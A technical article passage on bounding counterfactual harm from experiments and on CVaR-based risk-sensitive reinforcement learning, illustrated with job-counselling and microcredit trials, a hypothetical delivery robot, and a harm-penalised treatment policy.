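In Kallus's version with normal distributions, outcomes have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 under both actions, so a trial finds no difference between the actions. The average effect on the worst-affected 10% is −1.75√(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. This effect is 0 when ρ = 1, about −2.5 when ρ = 0, and −3.5 when ρ = −1.

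The same distinction applies to percentiles. *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Ren, 2025) sorts eleven measures of a treatment's effect by whether they depend on the coupling. The difference between the tenth percentiles of two outcome distributions doesn't depend on it, but the tenth percentile of individual differences does. If the treatment was not randomised, the data may not determine a single value even for the first kind of measure.

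Kallus quotes the economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who argue that a policymaker's preferences over outcome distributions should govern the choice. Kallus replies that this treats the policymaker as someone choosing between lotteries, while someone concerned with equity should focus on individuals. Both views have merit. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be would have no reason to object to the programme, but the fourth person, who does know, would have a strong reason. If the policymaker's main concern is poverty, the CVaR of outcomes is the better guide, because the person a programme hurts most may have started with the most.

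### Two estimates that err towards optimism

A trial can give an upper bound on the CVaR of individual effects, though it can't determine the CVaR itself. If D is again the individual effect, CVaR_α(D) is the average effect on the worst-affected fraction α, so the average effect on any other group of the same size is at least as high.

First, take the people who end up worst off under the programme. Their average outcome is CVaR_α(Y_a), which equals their average outcome under the default plus their average effect. The former is at least CVaR_α(Y_ā) and the latter is at least CVaR_α(D). Therefore CVaR_α(Y_a) ≥ CVaR_α(Y_ā) + CVaR_α(D), or

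CVaR_α(D) ≤ CVaR_α(Y_a) − CVaR_α(Y_ā)

The right-hand side is the negative of the added risk measured by CVaR. An agent that penalises this added risk therefore never overstates the loss to the people it hurts most, and usually understates it. In the example, it puts the loss at 0 when the true loss for the worst 25% is 3.

Second, let X stand for a person's recorded characteristics, or covariates, and let τ(X) be the average effect among people who share them. The people with the lowest values of τ(X) also form a group of size α, so

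CVaR_α(D) ≤ CVaR_α(τ(X))

Kallus proves that group averages alone can't give a lower ceiling, because the programme might have the same effect on everyone in a group. Suppose only the third and fourth people have a degree. The average effect is +1 for people without a degree and (1 − 3)/2 = −1 for people with one. The CVaR of group averages over the worst 50% is −1, which happens to be the true value. Over the worst 25% it is still −1, but the true value is −3.

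This ceiling holds even if the effects are predicted badly. If the statistical model picks the wrong people as the worst affected, their average effect is higher than that of the people who are actually worst affected, so the estimate only becomes more optimistic. Kallus can therefore use a simple linear regression to rank people in the French data without assuming that effects are linear.

Both ceilings also give minimum values for expected harm. Multiplying CVaR_α(D) by −α gives the net loss among the worst-affected fraction, spread over the whole population. This is largest when the fraction includes everyone who loses and nobody who gains, and it then equals expected harm. In the example the fraction is 25% and the result is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Applying the same step to group averages gives

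expected harm ≥ E[ max(0, −τ(X)) ]

With the degree as the only covariate, the minimum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that relies on this minimum would miss a third of the harm.

### Pairing outcomes by rank

The outcome distributions also set an upper limit on expected harm. Line up the outcomes under each action from worst to best, and write Q_a(u) for the outcome at rank u, so that Q_a(0.1) is the tenth percentile. Pairing outcomes of the same rank gives the lowest expected harm that fits the data, and pairing them in opposite order gives the highest:

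lowest = average over u of max(0, Q_ā(u) − Q_a(u))

highest = average over u of max(0, Q_ā(u) − Q_a(1 − u))

To see why, imagine two people, one going from 1 to 4 and the other from 4 to 1. The second loses 3. If they swap their outcomes under the programme, neither loses anything. Total harm never rises when a swap gives the better programme outcome to the person who does better under the default, and enough of these swaps lead to the same-rank pairing. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (Galichon and Henry, 2026), which reviews the mathematics of optimally matching two distributions, sets out the general result. Same-rank pairing minimises the average of any convex function of the difference between two outcomes, and the loss max(0, Y_ā − Y_a) is such a function. Reversing the order of one set of outcomes gives the upper limit. Blends of the two pairings produce every value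 in between, so no tighter limits are possible without more information.

For the four people, the limits are 0 and (1 + 3)/4 = 1. The harm rate follows a different rule because it ignores the size of losses. Pairing in opposite order makes half the people worse off, but three quarters are worse off if the people with 2, 3 and 4 each drop by one and the person with 1 rises to 4.

One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if its shortfall probability is equal or lower at every threshold. The outcome at each rank is then at least as good, so the lower limit on expected harm is zero. If an action dominates the default, the outcome distributions therefore can't prove that it does harm. They rarely rule harm out either, because the upper limit is zero only if the worst outcome under the action is at least as good as the best outcome under the default. Treating Ana and Ben dominates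 not treating them, yet the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 5.

A one-sided penalty on added risk never stops an action that dominates the default, however much harm the action does within the limits. If the action does not dominate the default, it must leave somebody worse off, and it raises the probability of a shortfall for at least one threshold. CVaR and downside variance may still fail to reflect the harm. Suppose a programme replaces outcomes of 1 and 4 with 2.5 for everyone. Neither measure gets worse at any setting, but the person who would have had 4 loses 1.5, and expected harm is 0.75 under any coupling.

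### The formula for a yes-or-no outcome

In the French study, each person either finds work or doesn't, so the switch dominates the default if it raises the re-employment rate at all. The outcome CVaR is zero under both programmes for tail fractions up to about 74%, because everyone in the tail is out of work.

For such outcomes, we can write down the CVaR of individual effects exactly. Let q be the harm rate and ATE the average treatment effect. A share q of people have an effect of −1, a share q + ATE have an effect of +1, and the rest have an effect of 0. As the tail fraction α grows, it takes in these groups from the bottom up:

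- If α is at most q, everyone in the tail loses a job, and the average effect is −1.
- If α is between q and 1 − q − ATE, the tail also includes unaffected people, and the average is −q/α.
- If α is larger still, the tail includes a share α − (1 − q − ATE) of people who gain a job. The total effect is α − 1 + ATE, and the average is 1 − (1 − ATE)/α.

The correct value is always the largest of the three:

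CVaR_α(D) = max{ −1, −q/α, 1 − (1 − ATE)/α }

*What's the Harm?* prints the last term of this formula with a sign error, as 1 − (ATE − 1)/α. At α = 100%, the CVaR must equal the average effect (ATE). The corrected term does, but the printed one gives 2 − ATE, which is above the largest possible effect of 1 whenever the ATE is below 1.

The formula changes how we should read the figure of 56%, because the sign of the CVaR of individual effects depends very little on how many people lose. Suppose just one person in 1,000 ended up without a job because of the switch. The worst-affected 56% would then consist of these people and many others whom the switch didn't affect, so the average effect in that group would be slightly negative. Since the average effect across everyone is 1.22 points, the CVaR is below zero for every tail fraction under 98.8% if anyone is harmed.

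Kallus's estimate concerns group averages, but the same caution applies. If, for illustration, 56% of people became 1 percentage point less likely to find work and the other 44% became 4 points more likely, the average effect would be about +1.2 points, as in the study. The harm rate would then be at least 0.56%, or between five and six people in 1,000. The 56% may even include groups that gain a little, as long as the losses of others outweigh those gains.

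Kallus notes that a change with a positive average effect can make no more than half of all people worse off. The upper bound on the harm rate is lower here, at about 25%, the share of people who find work under the private programme. The study gives good evidence that the switch hurts some recognisable groups on average, but it doesn't show that most people, or even a quarter of them, would be worse off.

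Lambros and Melo (2025), in *Welfare at Risk*, turn the group-average ceiling into a statement about fractions of the population. They fix a loss, such as one that would push someone below a poverty line, and ask what fraction of people lose that much. They bound the buffered probability of exceedance, which is the largest fraction whose average loss reaches the chosen level. It can be larger than the share who individually lose that much. Among the four people, the worst-affected half lose 1 on average, although only one person loses anything. Kallus's 56% is the same kind of figure, with the loss set at zero.

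### Narrowing the range with covariates

The evidence of harm in the French data depends on which covariates the researcher uses. Kallus finds no significant risk when he uses only age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region. *What's the Harm?* uses the same experiment to estimate a lower limit on the harm rate for switching from private to public counselling and for replacing the standard service with either kind. All three limits are zero without covariates, but with the full set, the limits and their confidence intervals are above zero. The covariates predict little, however, so the harm that can be proved from the data is small.

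Covariates narrow the range, as the blood test did for the two drugs, because a coupling must then pair outcomes within each group. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that finding the limits within each group and then averaging them never widens the range. If the limits are calculated from the whole population instead, a loss in one group can cancel a gain in another.

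Knowing who has a degree narrows the range of expected harm for the four people from 0–1 to 0.5–0.75. The outcomes of the two people without a degree go from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3, so neither can lose under any pairing. The outcomes of the two with a degree go from 3 and 4 to 1 and 4, so together they lose 2 or 3, depending on the pairing.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) construct a more extreme case in *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport*. Treatment raises outcomes by 2 on average in one half of the population and lowers them by 2 in the other half, so the overall distribution stays the same. We calculate that expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 1.01 without the covariate, and from 1.00 to 1.01 with it.

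Exact matching works when there are a few large groups, but hardly anyone can be matched on a covariate such as income, because few people share exactly the same value. Lin and colleagues instead allow pairs whose covariates differ, but penalise the difference. Any penalty gives valid limits that are at least as narrow as those without covariates, and a larger penalty brings them closer to the limits from exact matching. Their theory assumes a smooth function of the two outcomes, so as stated it doesn't cover expected harm, which has a kink where losses begin.

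*Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (Fava 2024, revised October 2026) starts from the simpler observation that subtracting the same number from a person's outcomes under both actions doesn't change the individual effect. Fava uses covariates to choose that number, which removes much of the variation between people, and then applies the usual limits to what is left. The resulting range is still valid if the number is chosen poorly, but it is wider.

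Fava applied the method to five randomised trials of microcredit, none of which had found a significant average effect on household income. Four compared people who were offered a small loan with people who weren't, and the Egyptian trial compared larger loans with smaller ones. The table shows the estimated range for the share of households whose income was lowered by the extra credit.

| Trial | Without covariates | With covariates |
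|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 4.0% to 97.3% | 10.8% to 94.6% |
| Egypt | 0.9% to 96.6% | 26.0% to 78.7% |
| Philippines, 2006 | 7.1% to 93.1% | 8.3% to 97.1% |
| Philippines, 2010 | 2.2% to 95.1% | 14.5% to 73.9% |
| South Africa | 3.3% to 91.3% | 2.8% to 87.6% |

Judged by outcome distributions alone, the larger loans in Egypt might have hurt almost nobody. With 97 covariates, the estimate is that they lowered income for at least 26% of households and raised it for at least 21%. Covariates made little difference in the earlier Philippine trial and the South African trial, and in each of these, sampling error made one of the limits looser.

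These estimates rely on large-sample approximations. A stricter method, which Fava designed to be valid for any sample size, gave a range of 0% to 100% in all five trials. The estimates also do not measure how much the households lost. Fava points out that some losses may be small and a normal result of risky investment, in which case borrowing could still have been a sensible decision.

When estimating such limits from many covariates, the researcher also has to work out which of several possible limits is the binding one in each group, and will sometimes get it wrong. *Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Aggregated Minimax Values* (Semenova, 2023) develops an estimator of the overall average that small mistakes of this kind hardly affect. On the Bosnian data, this approach shows a harm rate of at least 2.4%, compared with at least 10.8% for Fava's. More covariates don't always help in practice.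 In one of Fava's simulations with 500 people, a neural network gave wider limits with 20 covariates than with 10, although the extra 10 would have determined the harm rate exactly with unlimited data.

Even recent studies often report wide ranges. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefit. It also calculates the effects under rank invariance, the assumption that everyone keeps the same rank under both actions. This assumption yields a single distribution of effects, but it also gives the lowest expected harm that the data allow.

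Covariates can occasionally determine the harm rate exactly, as a reliable allergy test would for treatment 2. For graded outcomes, Fava shows that this happens if, within every group, the possible outcomes under one action don't overlap with those under the other.

### How much worse it could be

Group averages give only a minimum for the harm. To get a maximum, Kallus must assume a limit on how far people's effects differ from their group's average. If nobody does worse than their group's average by more than b, then CVaR_α(D) is at least CVaR_α(τ(X)) − b. Researchers rarely have grounds for choosing b, so Kallus also derives a bound from the variance of effects within groups. As with the antipsychotics, this variance depends on the unknown correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. Setting the correlation to −1 gives a bound that is always valid, and a higher value gives a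 more reassuring one.

In the French data, a correlation of 1 puts the lower limit very close to the ceiling, which would mean that the group averages capture nearly all of the risk. But a correlation of 1 is impossible in any group where the switch has an average effect, because for a yes-or-no outcome it means that each person has the same outcome under both programmes. With more realistic correlations, losses could be larger than the group averages show.

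The policy may also reach different people from those in the study. Lambros and Melo show in simulations that a ceiling estimated in one population can be too optimistic in another. They correct for this by taking the worst case over all populations whose mix of characteristics is within a chosen distance of the original. The guarantee holds only if that distance is large enough to cover the actual shift.

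A treatment can also harm people through one pathway even when its total effect on them is zero. Yan and colleagues separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. In their example, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect offsets that harm, while the reverse happens to the other half. Nobody is worse off overall, so the harm rate is zero, even though each pathway harms half the people. An agency that could change one part of a programme without the other would want to know this, but finding out requires stronger assumptions than randomising the programme provides.

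If the groups that lose can be identified, they can stay on private counselling while the others switch. Kallus warns that using every available characteristic to decide who switches is generally infeasible, for operational or ethical reasons. Where it is possible, *What's the Harm?* shows that the lower limit on the harm rate falls to zero, because no group that switches loses on average. The upper limit generally stays above zero, because some people in those groups may still miss out on jobs they would have found under the private programme.

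## A delivery robot that plans for its worst returns

Each case so far has involved a single choice, but many AI systems make long series of choices. Developers often train such systems through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The software, or agent, observes its situation (the state), takes an action, receives a reward, which may be negative, and moves to a new state. One complete run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Standard methods search for the policy with the highest average return, while risk-sensitive methods search for one that does well on another measure of the returns, often CVaR.

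Consider a made-up example. A delivery robot works in a town where one day in ten brings a storm, and it can take three routes:

- The default route returns 50 in good weather and −50 in a storm.
- A sheltered detour always returns 20.
- A shortcut returns 5 more than the default route, but in good weather it has a 1% chance of damage that costs 40.

Suppose first that the robot must choose a route before it knows the weather. The shortcut then returns 55 on 89.1% of days, 15 on 0.9% and −45 on 10%. The robot doesn't affect the weather, so we can measure harm by comparing routes on the same day. The detour loses 30 on every fine day, so its expected harm is 0.9 × 30 = 27. The shortcut does harm only when the robot is damaged and returns 15 instead of 50, so its expected harm is 0.009 × 35 = 0.315.

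| | Default | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 40 | 20 | 44.64 |
| CVaR (worst 10%) | −50 | 20 | −45 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 27 | 0.315 |

A robot that maximises CVaR takes the detour. Like the investment assistant that cancelled, it gives up a large average gain to escape a risk it didn't create. A robot that maximises the harm-penalised utility takes the shortcut if λ is below about 14.7 and the default route otherwise. It never takes the detour, because the detour has a lower mean than the default route and does more harm.

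### Damage outside the tail

The shortcut's CVaR of −45 doesn't reflect the damage. The worst 10% of days are all storms, and even a damaged robot returns 15 because the damage happens on otherwise good days. The CVaR would be the same if the damage reduced the return by 100 instead of 40. It would also be the same if the damage happened on half of all fine days, although the mean would fall to 27 and expected harm would rise to 15.75.

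Widening the tail doesn't solve the problem. The worst 10.9% of days include every case of damage, but the shortcut's CVaR at that level is still better than the default route's (−40.0 versus −41.7). The extra 5 that the shortcut earns in storms outweighs the damage in CVaR at every tail fraction and in downside variance at every target. A one-sided penalty on either measure is therefore always zero for the shortcut.

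The shortfall probability does reflect the damage if the threshold is between 15 and 50. With a threshold of 40, the default route falls short on 10% of days and the shortcut on 10.9%, and the difference is exactly the harm rate. A cap of 10.5% would permit only the default route. But a designer who worries about storms might set the threshold at 0, where the two routes look equally risky.

In this example, the return distributions alone are enough to prove the harm. Pairing the two routes' returns by rank gives a minimum expected harm of 0.315, which is the true value. CVaR misses this harm because it adds up gains and losses within the tail.

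### A plan that changes with the weather

Suppose the robot can now see the weather before it chooses. To maximise the CVaR of its return over all days, it should plan to take the detour in storms and the default route on fine days. The worst 10% of days then all return 20, so the CVaR is 20. If it planned to take the shortcut on fine days instead, the worst 10% would consist of the 0.9% of days with damage, which return 15, and 9.1% of days that return 20. The CVaR would then be 19.55.

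Suppose the robot recalculates CVaR when a fine day comes. The default route returns 50 for certain. On the worst 10% of fine days, the shortcut returns 15 one time in ten and 55 otherwise, so its CVaR is 51. The robot now prefers the shortcut, which its plan ruled out, even though the plan already allowed for fine days. This reversal, called time inconsistency, arises because the plan used the worst 10% of all days, while the new calculation uses the worst 10% of fine days.

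A robot that maximises its average return doesn't have this problem. Its overall average return is a weighted average of its average returns in each kind of weather, so the best plan makes the best choice in each. This property allows dynamic programming, the method behind most reinforcement learning. The agent solves the last decision first, gives each state a value, and works backwards. In this example the harm-penalised utility is also an average over days. A harm-averse robot with λ below about 13.1 plans to take the shortcut on fine days and still prefers it when a fine day comes.

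With CVaR, a designer can either hold the robot to its original plan or change the objective so that the robot would still choose that plan later. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) compares these approaches for an investor hedging a financial risk, and calls the first precommitment and the second time-consistent.

### Remembering a running total

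In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* that the robot can keep to its plan by remembering just one number alongside its current state. They start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which finds CVaR by searching over a cut-off c. Once c is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below c, and because this is an ordinary average, dynamic programming works again. After each reward, the agent subtracts the reward from c to find how much it still needs. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) describes this number as the budget left.

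The best cut-off for the robot is 20. On a fine day, the default route's return never falls below 20, while the shortcut's falls short by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 on average. A robot that remembers its cut-off therefore stays on the default route.

Bäuerle and Ott tried the method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 and makes five bets, each with an 80% chance of doubling the stake. If the tail is the worst 87.7% of cases, the gambler should stake everything each time, and ends up with either 160 or nothing. By our calculation, the chance of nothing is 67%. If the tail is the worst 2.5%, the gambler should never bet. If it is the worst 50.8%, the best policy is between these two. In simulations, that policy left the gambler with an average of 12.31 in the worst 50.8% of cases, whereas staking everything left nothing.

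The method can be slow because the agent has to solve a separate planning problem for each value of c it tries, and the running total can take an unlimited number of values. Researchers still use it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), for example, adds the remaining budget to the state when the agent learns its rewards from unreliable human judgements.

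A running total also helps an agent control the probability that its return falls below a target. That probability is the average of a variable that is 1 when the return misses the target and 0 otherwise, so dynamic programming applies to it in the same way. Bäuerle and Ott cite work from 1999 and 2004 that either maximised the chance of reaching the target or minimised the chance of missing it. To cap the probability of a miss, a designer can penalise the agent by a fixed amount for each miss and raise the penalty until the agent meets the cap.

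The best policy under a cap may be to choose at random. Suppose the robot must choose a route before seeing the weather, and its return may fall below 0 on at most 5% of days. The default route and the shortcut both break this limit. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the detour and the shortcut, its return falls below 0 on exactly 5% of days and averages 32.32, compared with 20 for the detour alone.

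### Remembering a risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed that the agent remember a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of an unlimited running total. The risk level is the share of outcomes from the current state onwards that belong to the overall tail. If the robot takes the detour in storms and the shortcut on fine days, the tail contains the worst 1% of fine days, which return 15, and 91% of storm days, which return 20. Fine days make up 9% of the tail, so the CVaR is 0.09 × 15 + 0.91 × 20 = 19.55, as before.

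They also gave another reason to use CVaR. The CVaR of the worst 10% equals the expected return if an adversary could make any sequence of events up to ten times as likely. In the robot's case, the adversary could make a storm with a 10% chance certain. An agent that maximises CVaR is therefore protected against some errors in its model of the world.

Chow and colleagues argued that their method finds the best policy if the agent tracks risk levels finely enough, and many researchers adopted it. Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail however finely the agent tracks risk levels. In their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In one it receives 10, and in the other it can take 0 for certain or gamble on a 60% chance of 100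 and a 40% chance of −50. The CVaR, the average return over the worst half of cases, is 0 if the agent plays safe and −14 if it gambles. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the risk-level method gives 4.

The error comes from the order of two steps. Finding the CVaR of a policy means fixing the policy and then finding its worst cases. The risk-level method fixes the weight on each state first and then lets the agent choose its best action in response, so the CVaR it computes can be better than any real policy achieves. The method still works for evaluating a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues note that their result doesn't affect methods based on a running total.

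Risk levels were appealing partly because an agent could solve the problem once and have the best policy for every degree of caution. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, construct a case in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level a user needs.

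### Applying CVaR at every step

The other way to remove time inconsistency is to change the objective. The agent values each state by the immediate reward plus the CVaR of the next state's value, instead of taking the CVaR of the whole return. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) uses this recursion in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

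*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines the property this achieves, time consistency. If two plans have the same loss now, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step onwards, a time-consistent measure must rate the first as no riskier overall. The paper cites a proof that, under standard conditions, every time-consistent measure applies a one-step measure repeatedly.

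When the delivery robot applies CVaR at every step, it takes the detour in storms and the shortcut on fine days, and replanning never changes this plan. But the plan's CVaR over all days is 19.55, lower than the 20 the robot could have achieved.

Step-by-step CVaR can also be far more pessimistic than the designer intended. Suppose a trip has two legs, each with an independent 10% chance of a storm that causes a loss of 50. Both storms occur on 1% of trips and exactly one occurs on 18%, so the average loss over the worst 10% of trips is (1 × 100 + 9 × 50) / 10 = 55. Step-by-step CVaR gives 100, because the worst 10% of outcomes on each leg are all storms. With ten legs it would give 500, a loss that occurs once in ten billion trips.

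The result also depends on when the agent gets information. If a forecast revealed the weather on both legs before the trip began, step-by-step CVaR would fall from 100 to 55, even though the distribution of costs would be the same. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that almost all step-by-step risk measures depend on more than the return distribution. This doesn't bring them any closer to counterfactual harm, because the timing of information, which an experiment can observe, doesn't show what would have happened under another action.

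### Indifference on fine days

If storms flood the detour, the robot's best return in a storm is −45, from taking the shortcut. On a fine day its return is 55, 50, 20 or 15, all above the tail. The CVaR of the whole return is therefore −45 whatever the robot does on fine days, so a robot that maximizes only CVaR is indifferent between the three routes on those days. It would still be indifferent if the shortcut damaged it every fine day.

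One of Bäuerle and Ott's examples has the same structure. An agent's first move incurs no loss, but the agent then has a 50% chance of getting stuck and incurring a loss at the next step. If it doesn't get stuck, it can choose between an action with no loss and one with half the loss of being stuck. The average loss over the worst half of cases is the same for both choices, so a policy that incurs the unnecessary loss still counts as optimal.

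When an agent's return is a running total, this indifference can extend to later losses. Once the agent has earned so much that no later loss could take it below its cut-off, nothing it does afterwards affects its CVaR. A robot that earned enough in the morning could damage itself all afternoon without worsening its CVaR.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

In large problems an agent can't calculate a value for every state, so it often learns by policy gradient. It runs a batch of episodes and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. The standard version for CVaR learns only from the worst episodes. With a batch of 400 and a tail of 5%, it uses 20 episodes and discards 380. It makes the actions in each of those 20 less likely, in proportion to how far that episode's return fell below the best of the 20.

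The delivery robot would therefore learn mostly from storms. On fine days it would get little or no feedback, even about how to avoid damage. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed that ignoring good episodes can also stop an agent from finding the policy with the best CVaR, a problem they call "blindness to success". This can happen even though fine days don't affect the robot's CVaR once it drives well.

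They tested agents in a maze with a short path through a guarded zone and a longer path around it. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a limit of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard is present and deducts an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path has the higher CVaR. During training, the standard CVaR agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but it never learned from them because none were among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes all reached neither the guard nor the goal and returned exactly −32. Because these returns were identical, they gave the agent no signal for changing its behavior.

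Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches don't help an agent escape this blindness to success. If the lowest 25% of returns are identical and the agent learns only from the lowest 5%, it has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million training steps, even with batches of 400 episodes. In their remedy, the agent learns from all episodes at first and gradually narrows to the tail, while the designer makes dangerous conditions more common during training. The maze required both changes. When dangerous conditions weren't made more common, the agent learned the short path, and it stayed blind to its successes if it learned only from the tail from the start.

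Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, found a way to use every episode without controlling the environment. They keep the good episodes but cut their returns down to a cap. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the upper edge of the tail under the best policy. They tested this in a harder version of the maze, where the total penalty for steps was limited only by the end of the episode at 161 steps. The tail was again 5%. They compared their method with the standard CVaR gradient and with a version based on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and trained each method six times from different random starting points.

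| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Didn't learn to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Six runs per method is a small sample, but the difference is large. The result depends on the minimum the designer sets for the cap, which the agent estimates as it learns. In the mazes, a minimum equal to the theoretically correct cap worked worse than a lower one, because agents settled on the short path before they discovered the long one. In a simpler maze with discrete positions, the PPO version also found the long path every time, but it needed about twice as much training.

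Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a second learning signal, based on individual percentiles of the return, that can use every episode. They updated their agents after every 20 episodes, so with a tail of 10% the standard method had two episodes to learn from in each update. The standard method failed in their maze. Return capping reached high returns but didn't find the safe path in every run, while their method found it consistently over ten runs. In a simulated moon landing with a risky right-hand side, only their method learned to land on the left almost every time.

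These methods overcome blindness to success during training, but they leave the objective unchanged. With return capping, for example, the correct cap for the flooded detour is −45, so returns of 15 and 55 both count as −45. A robot that learned this objective perfectly would still have no incentive to avoid damage on fine days.

### Adding the mean

Since many policies can have the best possible CVaR, a designer can use the average return to choose between them. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues do this in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) by minimising expected cost among those policies. On four test problems, their method had a lower average cost than the leading earlier algorithm while keeping the CVaR optimal. A designer can also maximise a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. Wang and Cao extend their algorithm to such a combination in *Long-Run Conditional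 Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although their CVaR concerns the cost of single steps over the long run rather than whole episodes.

Any positive weight on the mean ends the indifference of the robot with the flooded detour. On fine days the default route returns 50, the detour 20 and the shortcut 55 − 0.4 = 54.6 on average, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the chance of damage rose above 12.5%, the average loss from damage would exceed the shortcut's extra 5 and the robot would go back to the default route.

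However, the mean counts each unit of damage only once, and gains on other days can cancel it. If the chance of damage on a fine day were 12%, the shortcut would return 50.2 on average, so the robot would still take it for a gain of 0.2. This gain is an expected benefit of 4.4 minus an expected harm of 4.2. A robot with an explicit harm penalty would refuse the shortcut on fine days at any λ above about 0.05.

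Adding the mean to CVaR still rewards the robot for avoiding storms. Suppose the robot maximises the mean plus k times CVaR in the original example, where it chooses before it sees the weather and the detour stays open. It takes the shortcut when k is below about 0.38 and the detour when k is higher. It never chooses the default route, because the shortcut has both a higher mean and a higher CVaR. A harm-averse robot with λ above 14.7 would choose the default route to avoid the damage.

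## HIV treatment with a penalty on the rate of harm

We could calculate the harm done by the delivery robot because the weather didn't depend on its route. Patient records don't show how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Jingyi Li, Peng Wu and Chengchun Shi use only records of past treatment to train an agent to avoid harming patients. To make up for the missing outcomes, they assume a correlation between a patient's outcomes under two treatments.

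The paper's opening example has four patients, who can each have surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery has the higher total outcome both times, so an agent that maximises the total operates twice and scores 18 + 12 = 30. But each time, surgery leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have, so the average harm rate is 1/2. If the agent operates only the first time, the total falls to 18 + 11 = 29 and the average harm rate falls to 1/4.

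Li, Wu and Shi build this trade-off into the reward. At each step, the agent receives

R = Y − β × P(Y_a < Y_ā | x)

where x is the patient's current state, ā is the default action and β is the weight on harm. In the example, the second operation raises the average outcome by (12 − 11)/4 = 0.25 and has a harm rate of 0.5. The agent therefore stops performing it once β is above 0.5.

Richens and colleagues penalise expected harm instead of the harm rate. A second version of the method, given in a supplement, also penalises expected harm.

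Training has two stages. First, the designer estimates the mean and standard deviation of the outcome for each action in each state, calculates harm rates from them, and subtracts β times the harm rate from every outcome in the records to get the reward. The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard method for learning from existing data. It starts with an arbitrary estimate of the total future reward of each action in each state. In each round, it adds each reward in the records to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and fits a new estimate to these sums. After the last round, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate.

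Only the rewards change, so a designer can use other learning algorithms in the second stage. The agent still maximises an ordinary average, so it avoids the time inconsistency of CVaR.

### The assumed correlation

To calculate harm rates, Li, Wu and Shi use a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Their Gaussian copula has one parameter, the correlation ρ. If the outcomes are also normally distributed, the individual effect is normal too, and the harm rate is

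Φ( (r_ā − r_a) / √(σ_a² + σ_ā² − 2ρσ_aσ_ā) )

Here r is the mean outcome in the patient's state, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point.

Suppose an action has a mean outcome of 10, the default has a mean of 9, and both have a standard deviation of 3. If the two outcomes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the individual effect has a standard deviation of √18 = 4.24, so the harm rate is Φ(−1/4.24) = 0.41. The table gives our calculations for other correlations, and its last column shows how large β must be before the agent prefers the default.

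| ρ | Standard deviation of effects | Harm rate | Expected harm | Agent prefers the default when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.93 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 109 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

In every row, the action and the default both have a variance of 9, and their CVaRs over the worst 10% are 4.7 and 3.7, respectively. No trial could show which row is correct. The harm rate is most sensitive to ρ when ρ is near 1, so a designer who believes the two outcomes are closely related still has to decide how closely.

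Koch and Imai's theorem on additive losses shows that a harm penalty cannot be learned from data alone, so this method also relies on a value of ρ chosen by the designer. Once ρ is fixed, the penalty depends only on means and standard deviations, which are interventional quantities. In practice, this makes the method a distributional proxy for harm, like variance or CVaR. For any given ρ, it assigns the same harm rate to both stories about Ana and Ben.

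But a penalty on the rate of harm doesn't always behave like a penalty on variance. If the action in the example kept its mean of 10 but its variance fell from 9 to 1, its harm rate at ρ = 1 would rise from 0 to 0.31. As with the antipsychotic, an action that evens out patients' results can harm those who would have done well without it.

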